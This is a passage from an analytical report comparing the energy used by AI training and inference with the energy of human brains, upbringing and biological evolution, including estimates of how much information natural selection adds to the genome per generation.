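More efficient hardware could greatly reduce the energy needed. At the brain's assumed efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 2 × 10²⁷ J, or 3 million years of the world's energy supply. At the Landauer limit, with Erdil's 100 to 1,000 bit erasures per FLOP, it would still take 3 × 10²² to 3 × 10²³ J, or 50 to 500 years of the world's energy supply.

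## Which comparison is fair

At a summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman called it "unfair" that critics compare the energy used to train an AI model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He argued that the person first needed 20 years of food and, before that, the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He said the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer the same question. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that AI has "probably" already caught up by that measure.

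Altman proposed two conflicting comparisons. One adds the energy used by past generations to the human side. The other counts only the energy per answer, which excludes both the AI's training run and the person's 20 years of food. Some of the coverage confused the two. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* took him to mean that AI has caught up once evolution is included, but in the longer quotation in NextDraft's *The Home Button*, he bases that conclusion on the energy per answer. The 100 billion people in the first comparison are a poor stand-in for evolution, because they ate about 10²² J of food, less than a five-hundred-millionth of the energy that photosynthesis has captured, and nearly all of evolution happened before any of them was born.

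### The replies

Tom's Hardware replied that if evolution counts for people, it should count for computers too, since people designed them.

Other critics refused to treat a childhood as an input. The Irish Times (2026) described the claim as a comparison with the energy needed to produce an economically productive human being. One Foot Tsunami's *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026) answered that "training humans" is rather the point of our existence. Wong (2026), in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity*, argued that comparing raising a child to developing a product shows an industry out of touch with what it means to be human.

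These objections don't change the energy totals, but they do affect how much of each total should be attributed to skilled work. Parents would feed their children even if the children never went on to do such work. The food supports a whole life, and skilled work is only one part of it. Attributing all 6.3 × 10¹⁰ J of a 20-year upbringing to the answers a person later gives at work therefore overstates the energy behind those answers. A training run supports no such life, so all of its energy should be attributed to the model's uses.

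Landymore made a similar point in *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*, that food and fuel at least keep people fed and warm, and asked why companies don't disclose their energy use if they are so efficient. The complaint about disclosure is fair in OpenAI's case. Altman has given a figure of 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) per ChatGPT query, but it dates from June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. Google has published a method along with its figure, so the calculations below use Google's number.

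Altman is right that nobody should compare the energy used in a whole training run with the energy used for a single human answer, because a training run serves a very large number of answers.

### What a child and a model start with

A newborn's brain already has much of its wiring, while a language model's weights usually start as random numbers. Foxxe Labs concludes in an essay that childhood only fine-tunes a brain that is mostly finished at birth. If so, the biological counterpart of a training run is evolution and childhood together.

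The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animal behaviour comes mostly from innate wiring shaped by evolution, and much less from learning after birth. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described pretraining as a crude kind of evolution. In 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime.

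Amodei's position best fits what a model learns. A model learns facts from its training text, such as the date of the French Revolution, that no genome contains and every child has to be taught. It also learns general abilities from that text, such as following a conversation, for which a child's inherited wiring gives a head start. The same gradient steps produce both, so nobody can say how much of the energy went to each.

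"Somewhere between evolution and learning" could mean any point in a range of about twenty orders of magnitude, from the energy of one growing body to the energy of all photosynthesis.

Models inherit things too. Some start from the weights of an earlier model, as the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 did. Their basic design, a network of connected units, came from the study of brains, as Olin-Ammentorp notes. Their largest inheritance is the training text. Foxxe Labs puts it at roughly 25 trillion words for a modern model, about 50,000 times what a dedicated reader gets through in a long life. If people wrote all of it at 300 words an hour, a common assumption for authors, the energy their bodies used while writing was:

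2.5 × 10¹³ words ÷ 300 words per hour × 3,600 seconds per hour × 100 W = 3 × 10¹⁶ J

This estimate is 27 times the energy of Grok 4's final run. It is probably too high, because training data includes duplicates, transcribed speech and text from other models. But even a tenth of it would exceed the energy of the run, and it excludes the energy used to raise the writers.

One could reply that the energy writers used shouldn't count towards training a model, because they wrote for human readers and training doesn't use up their books. A child also learns from parents, teachers and books, and nobody adds the energy used to build civilisation to the energy in the child's food. A fair comparison therefore counts culture for both or for neither. That leaves inherited brain wiring as the one input that only the child has.

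Evolution's energy also counts toward both the child and the model if the aim is to include everything that had to happen first, because without evolved people there would have been no engineers and no text. But counting it on both sides makes the comparison useless. Adding 5.7 × 10³⁰ J to a childhood and to a training run makes their ratio equal to 1 to fifteen decimal places and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Evolution's energy is informative only when it is added to one side, and that makes sense only if the question is what a learning process had to find for itself, since a model had to find its own wiring during training and a child did not.

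### One cost, many products

The same sunlight powered the evolution of humans, oak trees and other species, so the share of that energy assigned to humans depends on the accounting rule. The same problem arises when a sheep farmer buys feed and sells both wool and meat. There is no single correct way to split the cost of the feed between the two products, so accountants choose a rule, such as splitting it by weight or by selling price.

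Two rules for assigning humans a share of all photosynthesis sound reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of 30,000. The equal split among ten million living species, mentioned earlier, gives humans about 6 × 10²³ J. The other rule divides the total by current energy use. The bodies of 7.9 billion people use 7.9 × 10¹¹ W, or 0.32% of what photosynthesis stores, and 0.32% of 5.7 × 10³⁰ J is 1.8 × 10²⁸ J.

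Economists sometimes set limits on a product's share of a joint cost instead of choosing a rule for dividing it. The product should bear at least the cost that would vanish without it, and at most the cost of making it alone. Any figure between those limits is a convention. For humans the lower limit is close to zero, because if our ancestors had died out, plants would have captured the same sunlight and other animals would have eaten the food. The upper limit covers everything that human evolution depended on, which may include most of the energy that oxygen-producing microbes captured.

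There is a good argument, though, for attributing the full total to humans. Natural selection had no target, so it could not have used energy only on the branch that led to people. A full account of AI includes abandoned experiments, so a full account of evolution should include the species that never became intelligent. This supports using the total to measure how much energy passed through the whole process before human intelligence appeared, but not to measure the human share or how much energy the process needed.

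Training runs also have joint products, since the same model translates letters, writes software and drafts shopping lists. Analysts who divide the training energy evenly among all the model's answers are again only following a convention, one that assigns as much energy to a one-line reply as to a long piece of work.

### Energy with other uses

Evolution used far more energy than a training run, but the sunlight that fell on ancient oceans was free, and nobody had another use for it. A training run uses electricity that someone has to pay for and that hospitals or factories could use instead. Generating that electricity often means burning fuel and releasing carbon dioxide.

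This objection does not apply to childhood. Growing food uses farmland, fertiliser and diesel, all of which have other uses, so comparing a training run with an upbringing at least compares two uses of scarce resources.

The comparison also counts AI's energy as electricity and evolution's as the energy stored by photosynthesis, which are different stages in the conversion of sunlight to useful work. Solar panels turn roughly 20% of the light that hits them into electricity, so powering Grok 4's training run entirely from panels would have taken 5.6 × 10¹⁵ J of sunlight, the amount that Earth's surface absorbs in 0.07 seconds. Counting sunlight for both widens the gap, because it raises AI's figure fivefold but evolution's more than a thousandfold, to 8.5 × 10³³ J. Evolution's figure rises more because plants store so little of the light that reaches the ground.

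The energy used in evolution helps to explain where intelligence came from, but no present decision can recover it, so it gives no reason to prefer a chatbot or a person for a task today. Since both already exist, the relevant comparison is between the energy that each would add by doing the task.

The same reasoning excludes the training run when the comparison covers one question to an existing model, because the energy for training has already been used. Applying it to a whole industry is misleading, because this year's demand for answers funds next year's training. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) note in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* that a successful AI service may lead to more energy-intensive models and more frequent retraining. A company or government that plans for years of AI use should therefore add a share of the training energy to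 each answer.

### The energy of one answer

The median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 Wh (864 J), according to Google, which is enough energy to run a 20 W brain for 43 seconds or a 100 W body for 9 seconds. Altman's figure for an average ChatGPT query, 0.34 Wh, would run the same brain for 61 seconds.

So whether AI has caught up depends on the task. A person can name the capital of France in about two seconds, in which time the brain uses 40 J, a twentieth of the energy the median prompt takes. The same person might need half an hour and 36,000 J of brain energy to summarise a ten-page contract. A model can do it in one prompt, although a long document takes more energy than the median prompt.

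Models also use more energy on harder questions. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) tested models on Nvidia's B200 chips at their most energy-efficient settings and found an average of 4,625 J per response for problem solving, 25 times the average for a text conversation. A brain runs for nearly four minutes on 4,625 J. The models wrote ten times as many tokens when solving problems, and each token took more energy because long texts fill the chips' memory and leave room for fewer simultaneous requests. *Greening GenAI* cites a wider range, from 0.43 Wh for a prompt to ChatGPT-4o to more than 33 Wh for one to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The larger figure would run a brain for over an hour and a half, or a body for 20 minutes.

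*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that such averages mislead unless the reader knows how the model was served. The main reason is batching. Olin-Ammentorp gives a simple formula for the energy per token when a chip handles *b* requests together:

energy per token ≈ (*m* × *b* + *k*) ÷ *b*

Here *k* is the energy needed to fetch the model's weights from memory, which the chip does once for the whole batch, and *m* is the energy that each request adds. In a hypothetical case where *k* is 10 J and *m* is 0.1 J, each token would take 10.1 J with a single user and 0.2 J with 100 simultaneous users.

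Olin-Ammentorp used public measurements of 12 language models to compare them with the brain, which uses about 6 J per spoken word. At roughly two tokens per word, the models used less energy. That result supports Altman, but it depends on batching, which means processing many requests together. A brain serves one person and responds immediately. A model that controlled a robot, or ran on a machine with a single user, would lose much of its advantage.

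### Spreading the training run over its answers

Amortising a model's training energy means spreading it over all the answers the model gives. Grok 4's final training run used 310 GWh. If the model gave a trillion answers, each answer's share would be 0.31 Wh (1,120 J), slightly more than the energy used to produce the answer itself. The table adds Grok 4's training energy to Google's figure of 864 J per prompt, because xAI has not published a per-prompt figure.

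| Answers given | Training energy per answer | Total per answer | Same energy in brain time | Same energy in body time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.1 million J | 1.1 million J | 15.5 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 10 billion | 112,000 J | 112,000 J | 94 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 100 billion | 11,200 J | 12,000 J | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 1,120 J | 1,980 J | 99 seconds | 20 seconds |
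| 10 trillion | 112 J | 980 J | 49 seconds | 10 seconds |

A trillion answers is a generous assumption. A model giving a billion answers a day would need 2.7 years to reach it, and developers tend to replace their models sooner. The French company Mistral has published an audit that allows a rough check. According to the programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the results, training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and one answer of 400 tokens emits 1.14 grams. Even if training had emitted nothing, the total would account for only 18 billion such answers. Grok 4's training energy spread over 18 billion answers is 62,000 J per answer, which is what a brain uses in 52 minutes.

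Foxxe Labs puts the break-even point at about 1.2 billion answers, when the training energy per answer falls to the energy used to produce the answer itself. This figure applies only to heavy reasoning answers, because it divides the 21,600 MWh that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by 18 Wh per answer, the top of the essay's range. For simple answers at 0.3 Wh, the break-even point is 72 billion.

The split of a developer's energy between training and inference gives an estimate of the training energy per answer without a guess at the number of answers. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a finding from 2022 that about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy went to inference. If the other two-fifths went to training, including it would add two-thirds to the energy of each answer, raising it from 0.24 Wh to 0.40 Wh. Epoch AI's rough estimate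 that training, experiments and inference each take a third of AI power would raise it to 0.72 Wh, which is what a brain uses in 130 seconds. These shares describe whole companies or the whole industry, so they also cover models that failed or that hardly anyone used.

A fair comparison also spreads the energy of a person's upbringing over their working life. Working 2,000 hours a year for 40 years comes to 80,000 hours, so the 6.3 × 10¹⁰ J of an upbringing adds 790,000 J to each hour, or 219 W. That is more than twice the 100 W that the body uses while working. With upbringing included, a question that takes a person five minutes to answer requires 96,000 J, of which the body uses only 30,000 J during those five minutes.

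On that basis, Grok 4 would save as much energy as its final training run used after answering about 12 billion five-minute questions. If xAI's experiments and failed runs brought the total to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ J, the top of the range estimated earlier, it would take about 130 billion. This is the strongest version of Altman's case, and it works because one training run can serve millions of people while an upbringing serves one working life. It also relies on counting all the energy of an upbringing towards work, which his critics reject. If none of that energy is counted, Grok 4 would have to answer 38 billion questions to offset its final run.

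### People and models on the same task

Tomlinson and colleagues compared the carbon emissions of people and AI systems writing a 250-word page, and concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less. For the AI, they divided the 552 tonnes emitted in training GPT-3 by 300 million queries, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and served ten million queries a day. That gives 1.84 grams per query, and running the query adds 0.38 grams, for a total of 2.2 grams. For the human writer, they took a person's entire yearly emissions, including heating and travel, and counted 50 minutes' worth. An American emits about 1,400 grams in that time and an Indian about 180.

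Those inputs imply a ratio of about 640 between an American and ChatGPT, while the paper gives 1,100. The published ratio would be right if a query produced about 1.7 pages. The discrepancy matters much less than the choice of what to count. The study leaves out both the engineers who built the AI and the writer's parents, and it does not test whether the pages were equally good.

By the study's own method, most of the footprint of an AI-written page comes from the human user, which also weakens its headline claim. A person who spends a minute typing the request and four seconds waiting for the answer accounts for 30 grams, roughly 15 times as much as the AI.

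The same paper found a gap of 310 to 2,900 times for illustrations. It estimated that the image generator Midjourney takes 40 seconds per picture on a 400 W chip, or 16,000 J. It used typical prices and hourly rates to estimate that a human illustrator takes 3.2 hours per picture. If we count only the energy used by the illustrator's body, at 100 W, the picture takes 1.15 million J, and the gap shrinks to about 70 times.

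A follow-up study, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024), compares the energy used to write a 500-word page by a person and by Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion weights. For the model, the study starts with about 0.010 kWh for the AI chips, adds the rest of the server to reach 0.017 kWh, and multiplies by 1.17 for cooling and other overheads, which gives 0.0195 kWh, or 70,000 J. A person writing 300 words an hour needs 100 minutes for the page. For the person, the study counts an average American's home electricity use over that time, which is 0.85 kWh, or 44 times as much as the model uses.

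The same page gives very different ratios under other boundaries.

| What counts for the writer | Energy for one page | Compared with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 W | 120,000 J | 1.7 times |
| Home electricity, India | 240,000 J | 3.4 times |
| Whole body, 100 W | 600,000 J | 8.5 times |
| Home electricity, US | 3.1 million J | 44 times |
| All energy use, US | 60 million J | 860 times |

The rows for home electricity and for all US energy use come from Ren and colleagues, and the other two use the same wattages as the rest of this report. The Indian row shows how arbitrary a boundary can be. The average Indian uses only 40 W of electricity at home, less than the body uses, so a measure meant to capture the writer's way of life gives a smaller total than food alone.

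Ren and colleagues argue that environmental accounts should include more than the task itself, just as an employer pays for more than the calories burned in typing and in effect rents part of a person's life. This is a reasonable way to measure what supports an hour of paid work, but it poorly predicts what happens when a model takes over the work, because the writer still eats, heats a home and drives a car. Switching from a writer to a chatbot saves perhaps the electricity of the writer's laptop. At the 75 W that Tomlinson and colleagues assume, that is 450,000 J per page, which is still more than the 70,000 J Llama 3 uses. If the writer uses the laptop for something else, the model's energy use adds to the world's total.

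This study leaves out training for both the model and the human. The paper calls the exclusion fair and predicts that a model's training share will be small once enough people use it. By the working-life calculation above, the omission favours the human, whose upbringing would add 1.3 million J to the page. The estimate for the model also looks high by newer standards. It is about 80 times the energy of Google's median prompt, although a typical prompt may produce much less than 500 words. From its own measurement of Gemma, a small model with 2 billion weights, the paper estimates only 0.00024 kWh (860 J) for a page. It does not compare the quality of Gemma's writing with Llama 3's or a person's.

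Mathematics makes it easier to hold quality constant, because an answer is either right or wrong. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* measured the energy chips used per correct answer on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Models that scored above 80% used between 1.5 and 50 Wh, or 5,400 to 180,000 J. A contestant who solves all 15 problems in the allotted three hours spends an average of 12 minutes on each, during which the brain uses 14,400 J and the whole body 72,000 J. The most efficient models use less than half as much energy as that contestant's brain, and the least efficient use more than twice as much as the whole body. A contestant who uses the full three hours but solves only five problems uses 216,000 J of body energy per correct answer, more than any of these models. Including servers and cooling would raise the models'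 figures somewhat.

The comparison for programming is less favourable to AI when an agent works for hours. Zeke Hausfather's logs of coding agents, described earlier, imply that they used about 11 million J per day of use. A programmer's body uses 2.9 million J in an eight-hour working day, so the agents would have to do the work of about four people to match it on energy, or of 19 people if only the brain's energy counts. If the programmer's share of all American energy use counts, the working day takes 290 million J, and the agents used 4% of that. But Hausfather was working at the keyboard too, so the agents' energy use was in addition to his.

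### Matching questions to budgets

The table lists the energy budgets needed to answer each question. The AI figures are based on Google's median prompt and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Question | Budget for AI | Budget for biology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses less energy to answer a question, once trained? | Inference: 864 J | Brain or body for the time the answer takes: 20 or 100 J per second | AI, if a person needs more than 43 seconds (brain) or 9 seconds (body) |
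| Which uses less over years of use? | Inference plus a share of training: 1,980 J at a trillion answers | Body plus a share of upbringing: 96,000 J for five minutes' work | AI, above about 12 billion five-minute questions (final run only) |
| Which needs less energy to learn, given its starting point? | Final training run: 1.1 × 10¹⁵ J | One childhood: 1.3 × 10¹⁰ J (brain) to 6.3 × 10¹⁰ J (body) | The person, by a factor of 18,000 to 90,000 |
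| Which process used less energy to produce intelligence without inherited wiring? | All development: 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ J, with human text and design free | Evolution: 7.9 × 10²⁰ J (direct ancestors) to 5.7 × 10³⁰ J (all photosynthesis) | AI, by a factor of at least 60,000 |
| How much energy did everything behind each one take? | Evolution, culture and development | Evolution, culture and upbringing | Practically equal, because evolution dominates both |
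| How does giving a task to AI change energy use today? | The added electricity | Whatever the person stops using, often close to nothing | Usually an increase |

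## How much natural selection learns for the energy it uses

Natural selection stores its results in DNA, so we can also judge evolution's energy budget by dividing it by the information in the human genome. Each bit took about 10²¹ J if we count all photosynthesis, which is more than the world's energy supply for a year, or about 10¹¹ J if we count only the metabolism of direct human ancestors. Even the smaller figure is more than thirty orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but much of that energy did not help add information to the genome.

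### The information in a genome

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter, called bases, so each letter can store two bits. Counts of the human genome range from about 3 to 3.1 billion letters, which can hold at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 to 775 megabytes (MB). Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, expect the true content to be far lower, because much of the sequence is partly random. On their definition, a letter carries information to the extent that selection made it more likely than chance would have. If evolution ran twice under identical conditions, the letters that selection had fixed would be the same both times, and the others would probably differ.

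Biologists estimate how much of the genome matters by comparing species. Where mutations do harm, their carriers leave fewer descendants, so the sequence changes more slowly than it would by chance. Geneticists call such sequence constrained. Early comparisons put the constrained share of the human genome at 5 to 6%. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) raised the estimate to 8.2% by including sequence that matters only in some mammal lineages. The Zoonomia project later compared 240 mammal species and found that at least 11.6% is constrained (Ponting, 2023, *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*). *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* estimates that mutations could be harmful at 9.0 to 9.2% of the letters in DNA that does not code for proteins.

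In 2012 the ENCODE consortium gave a much higher estimate, calling 80% of the genome functional. It based this on biochemical activity, which is a weak test of function. Ponting reports that 88% of the 15.6 million places where regulatory proteins bind to human DNA show no sign that selection preserves them. Grens, in *Most of Human Genome Nonfunctional*, describes a 2017 calculation that at most 25% of the genome can be functional. More functional DNA means more harmful mutations in each child, and at 80% every couple would need about 15 children for selection to remove them. Hledík and colleagues cite later work that disputes how severe this limit is.

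| Part of the genome counted | Share | Most information it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained (Rands and colleagues) | 8.2% | 5.1 × 10⁸ bits (63 MB) |
| Constrained (Zoonomia, in Ponting) | at least 11.6% | 6.6 × 10⁸ bits (83 MB) |
| Functional, upper limit (in Grens) | 25% | 1.5 × 10⁹ bits (188 MB) |
| Functional (ENCODE, in Grens) | 80% | 4.8 × 10⁹ bits (600 MB) |
| Whole genome | 100% | 6 × 10⁹ bits (750 MB) |

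These figures count two bits per letter, which is too many for most constrained sequence because different sequences can often do the same job. But DNA with no detectable constraint may still hold information, spread too thinly to detect at any single letter. The working estimate of 6.6 × 10⁸ bits is reasonable, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

### One bit per generation

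Selection gains information by eliminating alternatives. If half of a population has blue eyes and half brown, and eventually only blue-eyed animals remain, the species has gained one bit. The geneticist Motoo Kimura gave a formula for the rate in 1961, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*:

bits per generation = substitutional load ÷ ln 2

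Substitutional load is the fitness that a population lacks because some of its members still carry the worse version of a gene. Suppose one organism in 1,000 carries a better version. By chance alone, that version would take over the population with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so its success provides log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, of information. In the simplest case, where each organism has one copy of the gene, the load summed over all the generations of the takeover is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. Dividing by ln 2 gives the same 10 bits.

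Kimura took the load to be 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. The load figure depends on a hypothesis that species evolve towards the mutation rate that minimises their total load. Kimura (1960) supports this hypothesis in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* by noting that it also predicts mutation figures fairly close to those observed in fruit flies. From this rate of 0.29 bits, Kimura estimated that animals had gained about 10⁸ bits (12.5 MB) in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began, which implies an average generation of about a year and a half.

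The neuroscientist Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 from the number of offspring:

bits per generation < log₂(offspring per pair ÷ 2)

In a stable population, an average of two offspring per pair survive to breed. A pair with four offspring therefore loses half of them, and selection can add at most one bit of information per generation. With 16 offspring, the limit is three bits. Accidents kill well-adapted animals too, so the real gain is smaller. This gain is split among all the species' traits, so an improvement in the immune system leaves less for the brain.

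*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of all 40 bits arising together is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten of four bits each. At each stage, one animal in 16 has the right four bits by luck. These animals have a 2% advantage, so they take about 130 generations to become half the population, and the ten stages take about 1,300. That is a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, and it would be lower if the time spent waiting for useful mutations were included.

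### What sex adds

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* switches, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the less fit half dies. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex and on the order of √*G* bits with it.

The difference comes from recombination, the shuffling of both parents' genes in each child. It lets a descendant inherit useful mutations that arose in different animals, which would otherwise compete until one line of descent displaced the other. In a random population, the number of good switches has a standard deviation of √*G* ÷ 2, and removing the lower half of a bell curve raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations. For 10⁸ switches, a single round of deaths therefore raises the average by about 4,000 good switches. Shuffling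 then restores most of the variation, so selection can repeat the step.

Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd. A protein has to fold correctly, and its folding is not a sum of separate contributions from its letters. The chains of reactions that keep a cell alive fail if any one enzyme fails, so fitness is closer to a product than a sum. This is a strong objection to applying √*G* to new proteins or organs, but a weaker one for traits such as height, where many genes each make a small difference and adding their effects is a good approximation. MacKay claimed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes to an existing genome.

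The advantage of sex also depends on the kind of selection. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same square-root advantage under truncation selection, in which all individuals above a fixed line breed and the rest die. Selection in nature is rarely so exact. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models populations in which luck also affects an animal's traits, and there asexual populations always adapt faster than sexual ones. If luck has too large an effect, the sexual population stops adapting altogether.

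Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound:

bits gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

*N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequal the members' expected numbers of offspring are. It is zero if these numbers are equal and one bit if only half the population can breed. The model allows for random mutation and luck, and it holds for any form of selection in a population of constant size.

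The new bound is higher than the older ones by a factor of up to *N*, but populations approach it only when selection on each gene is weak. Suppose a useful gene appears in one member of a population of 100. If only that member breeds, the gene is certain to take over, and the population gains log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, using 6.6 units of *C*. Weak selection only improves the gene's odds of taking over, so the population gains less in total, but it can gain up to 100 bits per unit of *C*. Under strong selection, most of *C* goes toward making the gene spread faster, which doesn't increase the information the population finally retains.

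In one simulation, a population of 40 organisms, each with 1,000 genes, maintained 88 bits of information, less than a tenth of a bit per gene. No single gene looked much different from chance, but together the genes shifted the trait under selection far from its random value.

| Model | Main assumptions | Limit per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Fitter genes replace others at a standard rate | 0.29 bits |
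| Worden | An animal's own genes set its chance of breeding, with or without sex | 1 bit for four offspring per pair |
| MacKay, without sex | Additive fitness, and the less fit half dies | About 1 bit |
| MacKay, with sex | The same, with recombination | About √*G*, or 10⁴ bits for *G* = 10⁸ |
| Hledík and colleagues | Constant population, any form of selection | *k* × *N* × *C*, or 600 bits in their human example |

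The human example assumes a population of 10,000 and a *C* of 0.03. At 600 bits per generation, a million generations would add 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The slower limits are also compatible with the size of the constrained genome. Kimura's 10⁸ bits are about a sixth of the working estimate, but they cover only the last 500 million years, and animals inherited much of their genome from earlier life.

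### Energy per bit

Dividing the energy budgets from earlier sections by these amounts of information gives the energy per bit.

| Energy counted | Information counted | Joules per bit |
|---|---|---|
| All photosynthesis, 5.7 × 10³⁰ J | Whole genome, 6 × 10⁹ bits | 9.5 × 10²⁰ |
| All photosynthesis | Constrained part, 6.6 × 10⁸ bits | 8.6 × 10²¹ |
| Direct ancestors, 7.9 × 10²⁰ J | Whole genome | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
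| Direct ancestors | Constrained part | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| Direct ancestors | Brain design, 10⁷ bits | 7.9 × 10¹³ |

The lowest figure, 1.3 × 10¹¹ J, is about the food energy needed to raise two people to age 20. It is 4 × 10³¹ times the Landauer limit. The figure based on all photosynthesis and the whole genome is 3 × 10⁴¹ times the limit.

Splitting the energy of photosynthesis equally among ten million living species, as before, would lower the figure in the first row to about 10¹⁴ J per bit. But related species share much of their DNA, so this would count the same information many times.

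The brain row uses Worden's estimate. Animals have had brains for about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into brain design, the total is at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB. Worden concludes that the design of the human brain differs from that of other primates by a few percent at most, and that human brains grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits. Worden counts the last 2 million years as 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. With 25-year generations there were 80,000, but even a full bit per generation for the brain would add less than 1% to the total. Worden's conclusion would not hold if MacKay's rates applied to brains.

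Calculating the energy for a single generation gives similar numbers. On Winfield's assumptions, 10,000 ancestral mammals used a total of 7.3 × 10¹¹ J by the time they reproduced. That is 7.3 × 10¹¹ J per bit if the population gained one bit per generation, or 1.2 × 10⁹ J per bit if it gained 600. Under Worden's limit, a population a thousand times larger would need a thousand times as much energy per bit. Under the newer bound, the maximum information gain rises with the population, so the minimum energy per bit stays the same.

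### Why evolution uses so much

Almost none of this energy went into handling information. A mammal burns food to stay warm, move, digest and grow, and it would do so even if every member of its species were genetically identical and selection had no variation to act on. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of memory, so it is a poor guide to the energy needed to test whether a gene helps an animal survive a winter.

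Most selection also had nothing to do with intelligence. Starvation, infection and cold often killed animals for reasons that had little to do with how well they could think. Much of the rest only preserved what had already evolved, because mutations damage working genes in every generation and selection has to keep removing them. In simulations by Hledík and colleagues, selection continues even after the population has stopped gaining information.

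Mutation may also limit how much a genome can hold. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, selection without sex can maintain only about 1/μ sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. With sex, the limit can be as high as 1/μ². At roughly the human rate, 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation, the limit without sex is 10⁸ letters, or 25 MB. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for a limit of about one bit per generation in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, also put the maximum for the human genome at 25 MB. A computer simulation contradicted that calculation, according to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*.

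Each life also provides very little evidence about any one gene. Take a gene that raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 51%. One carrier's survival or death provides about 0.0003 bits of evidence that the gene helps, so it takes about 3,500 lives to get one bit. Nor does the outcome show which of the animal's thousands of genes made the difference. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate correction for every weight.

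Animals learn far more than this during their lives, but almost none of it enters their DNA. A fox that has learned where the rabbits are can't pass that knowledge on through its genes, so its cubs have to learn for themselves or by watching. In *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, Krakauer (2011) argues that learning lets organisms get around the limit on how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome.

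### Running evolution again on purpose

Someone evolving intelligence in a computer could avoid many of these uses of energy. Simulated creatures need no oxygen, so the simulation can leave out the energy that cyanobacteria captured while filling the air with it. They need no immune systems, and they can breed as soon as a test ends. Digital copies are exact, so selection does not have to remove copying errors. The programmer can select for problem-solving alone, repeat each test to reduce the effect of luck, and copy what a parent learned into its offspring.

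Harsher selection gains more information per survivor, but each bit takes more tests. If each halving of the candidates gains one bit, keeping one in two takes two tests per bit, while keeping one in 1,024 gains ten bits from 1,024 tests, or about 100 tests per bit. Harsher selection also removes the variety that later generations need. Hledík and colleagues note that breeders who select too strongly make faster progress at first but less in the long run.

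Simulating a body can also take more energy than feeding a real one. Winfield's robot controllers, described earlier, took about 90 J each to test. Winfield spreads this over the ten-hour experiment to get 9 J an hour, about 2,000 times what a one-milligram animal uses. But each generation lasted only 36 seconds, so testing one controller used 9,000 J an hour, about two million times the animal's rate.

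The environment is harder to leave out because, by Krakauer's principle, organisms cannot become more complex than the environment that selects them. A simple test would therefore stop producing improvement once the candidates had mastered it. Winfield describes an experiment by Joshua Auerbach and Josh Bongard in which virtual creatures evolved more complex bodies in more complex landscapes. The experiment took 100 processor-years, although the creatures only had to move across ridged ice. At an assumed 10 W per processor, that is 3 × 10¹⁰ J, half the food energy of a 20-year upbringing.

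Predators, prey and rivals may have been essential to the evolution of intelligence, because they improved as human ancestors did and so kept the test difficult. Winfield expects that artificial evolution would need whole ecosystems of creatures evolving together. Making candidates compete against each other can save some of the energy this would take, since each contest tests both. But if intelligence also depended on something like hunting animals with very different abilities, the programmer would have to simulate those animals too.

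A rough total is still possible. Winfield estimates that a creature with as many synapses as a person would take 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much energy to test as the simple robot, or about 10¹² to 10¹⁴ J. Evolving Worden's 10 million bits of brain design at one bit per generation, with a population of 100, would take a billion tests:

10⁷ generations × 100 candidates × (10¹² to 10¹⁴ J) = 10²¹ to 10²³ J

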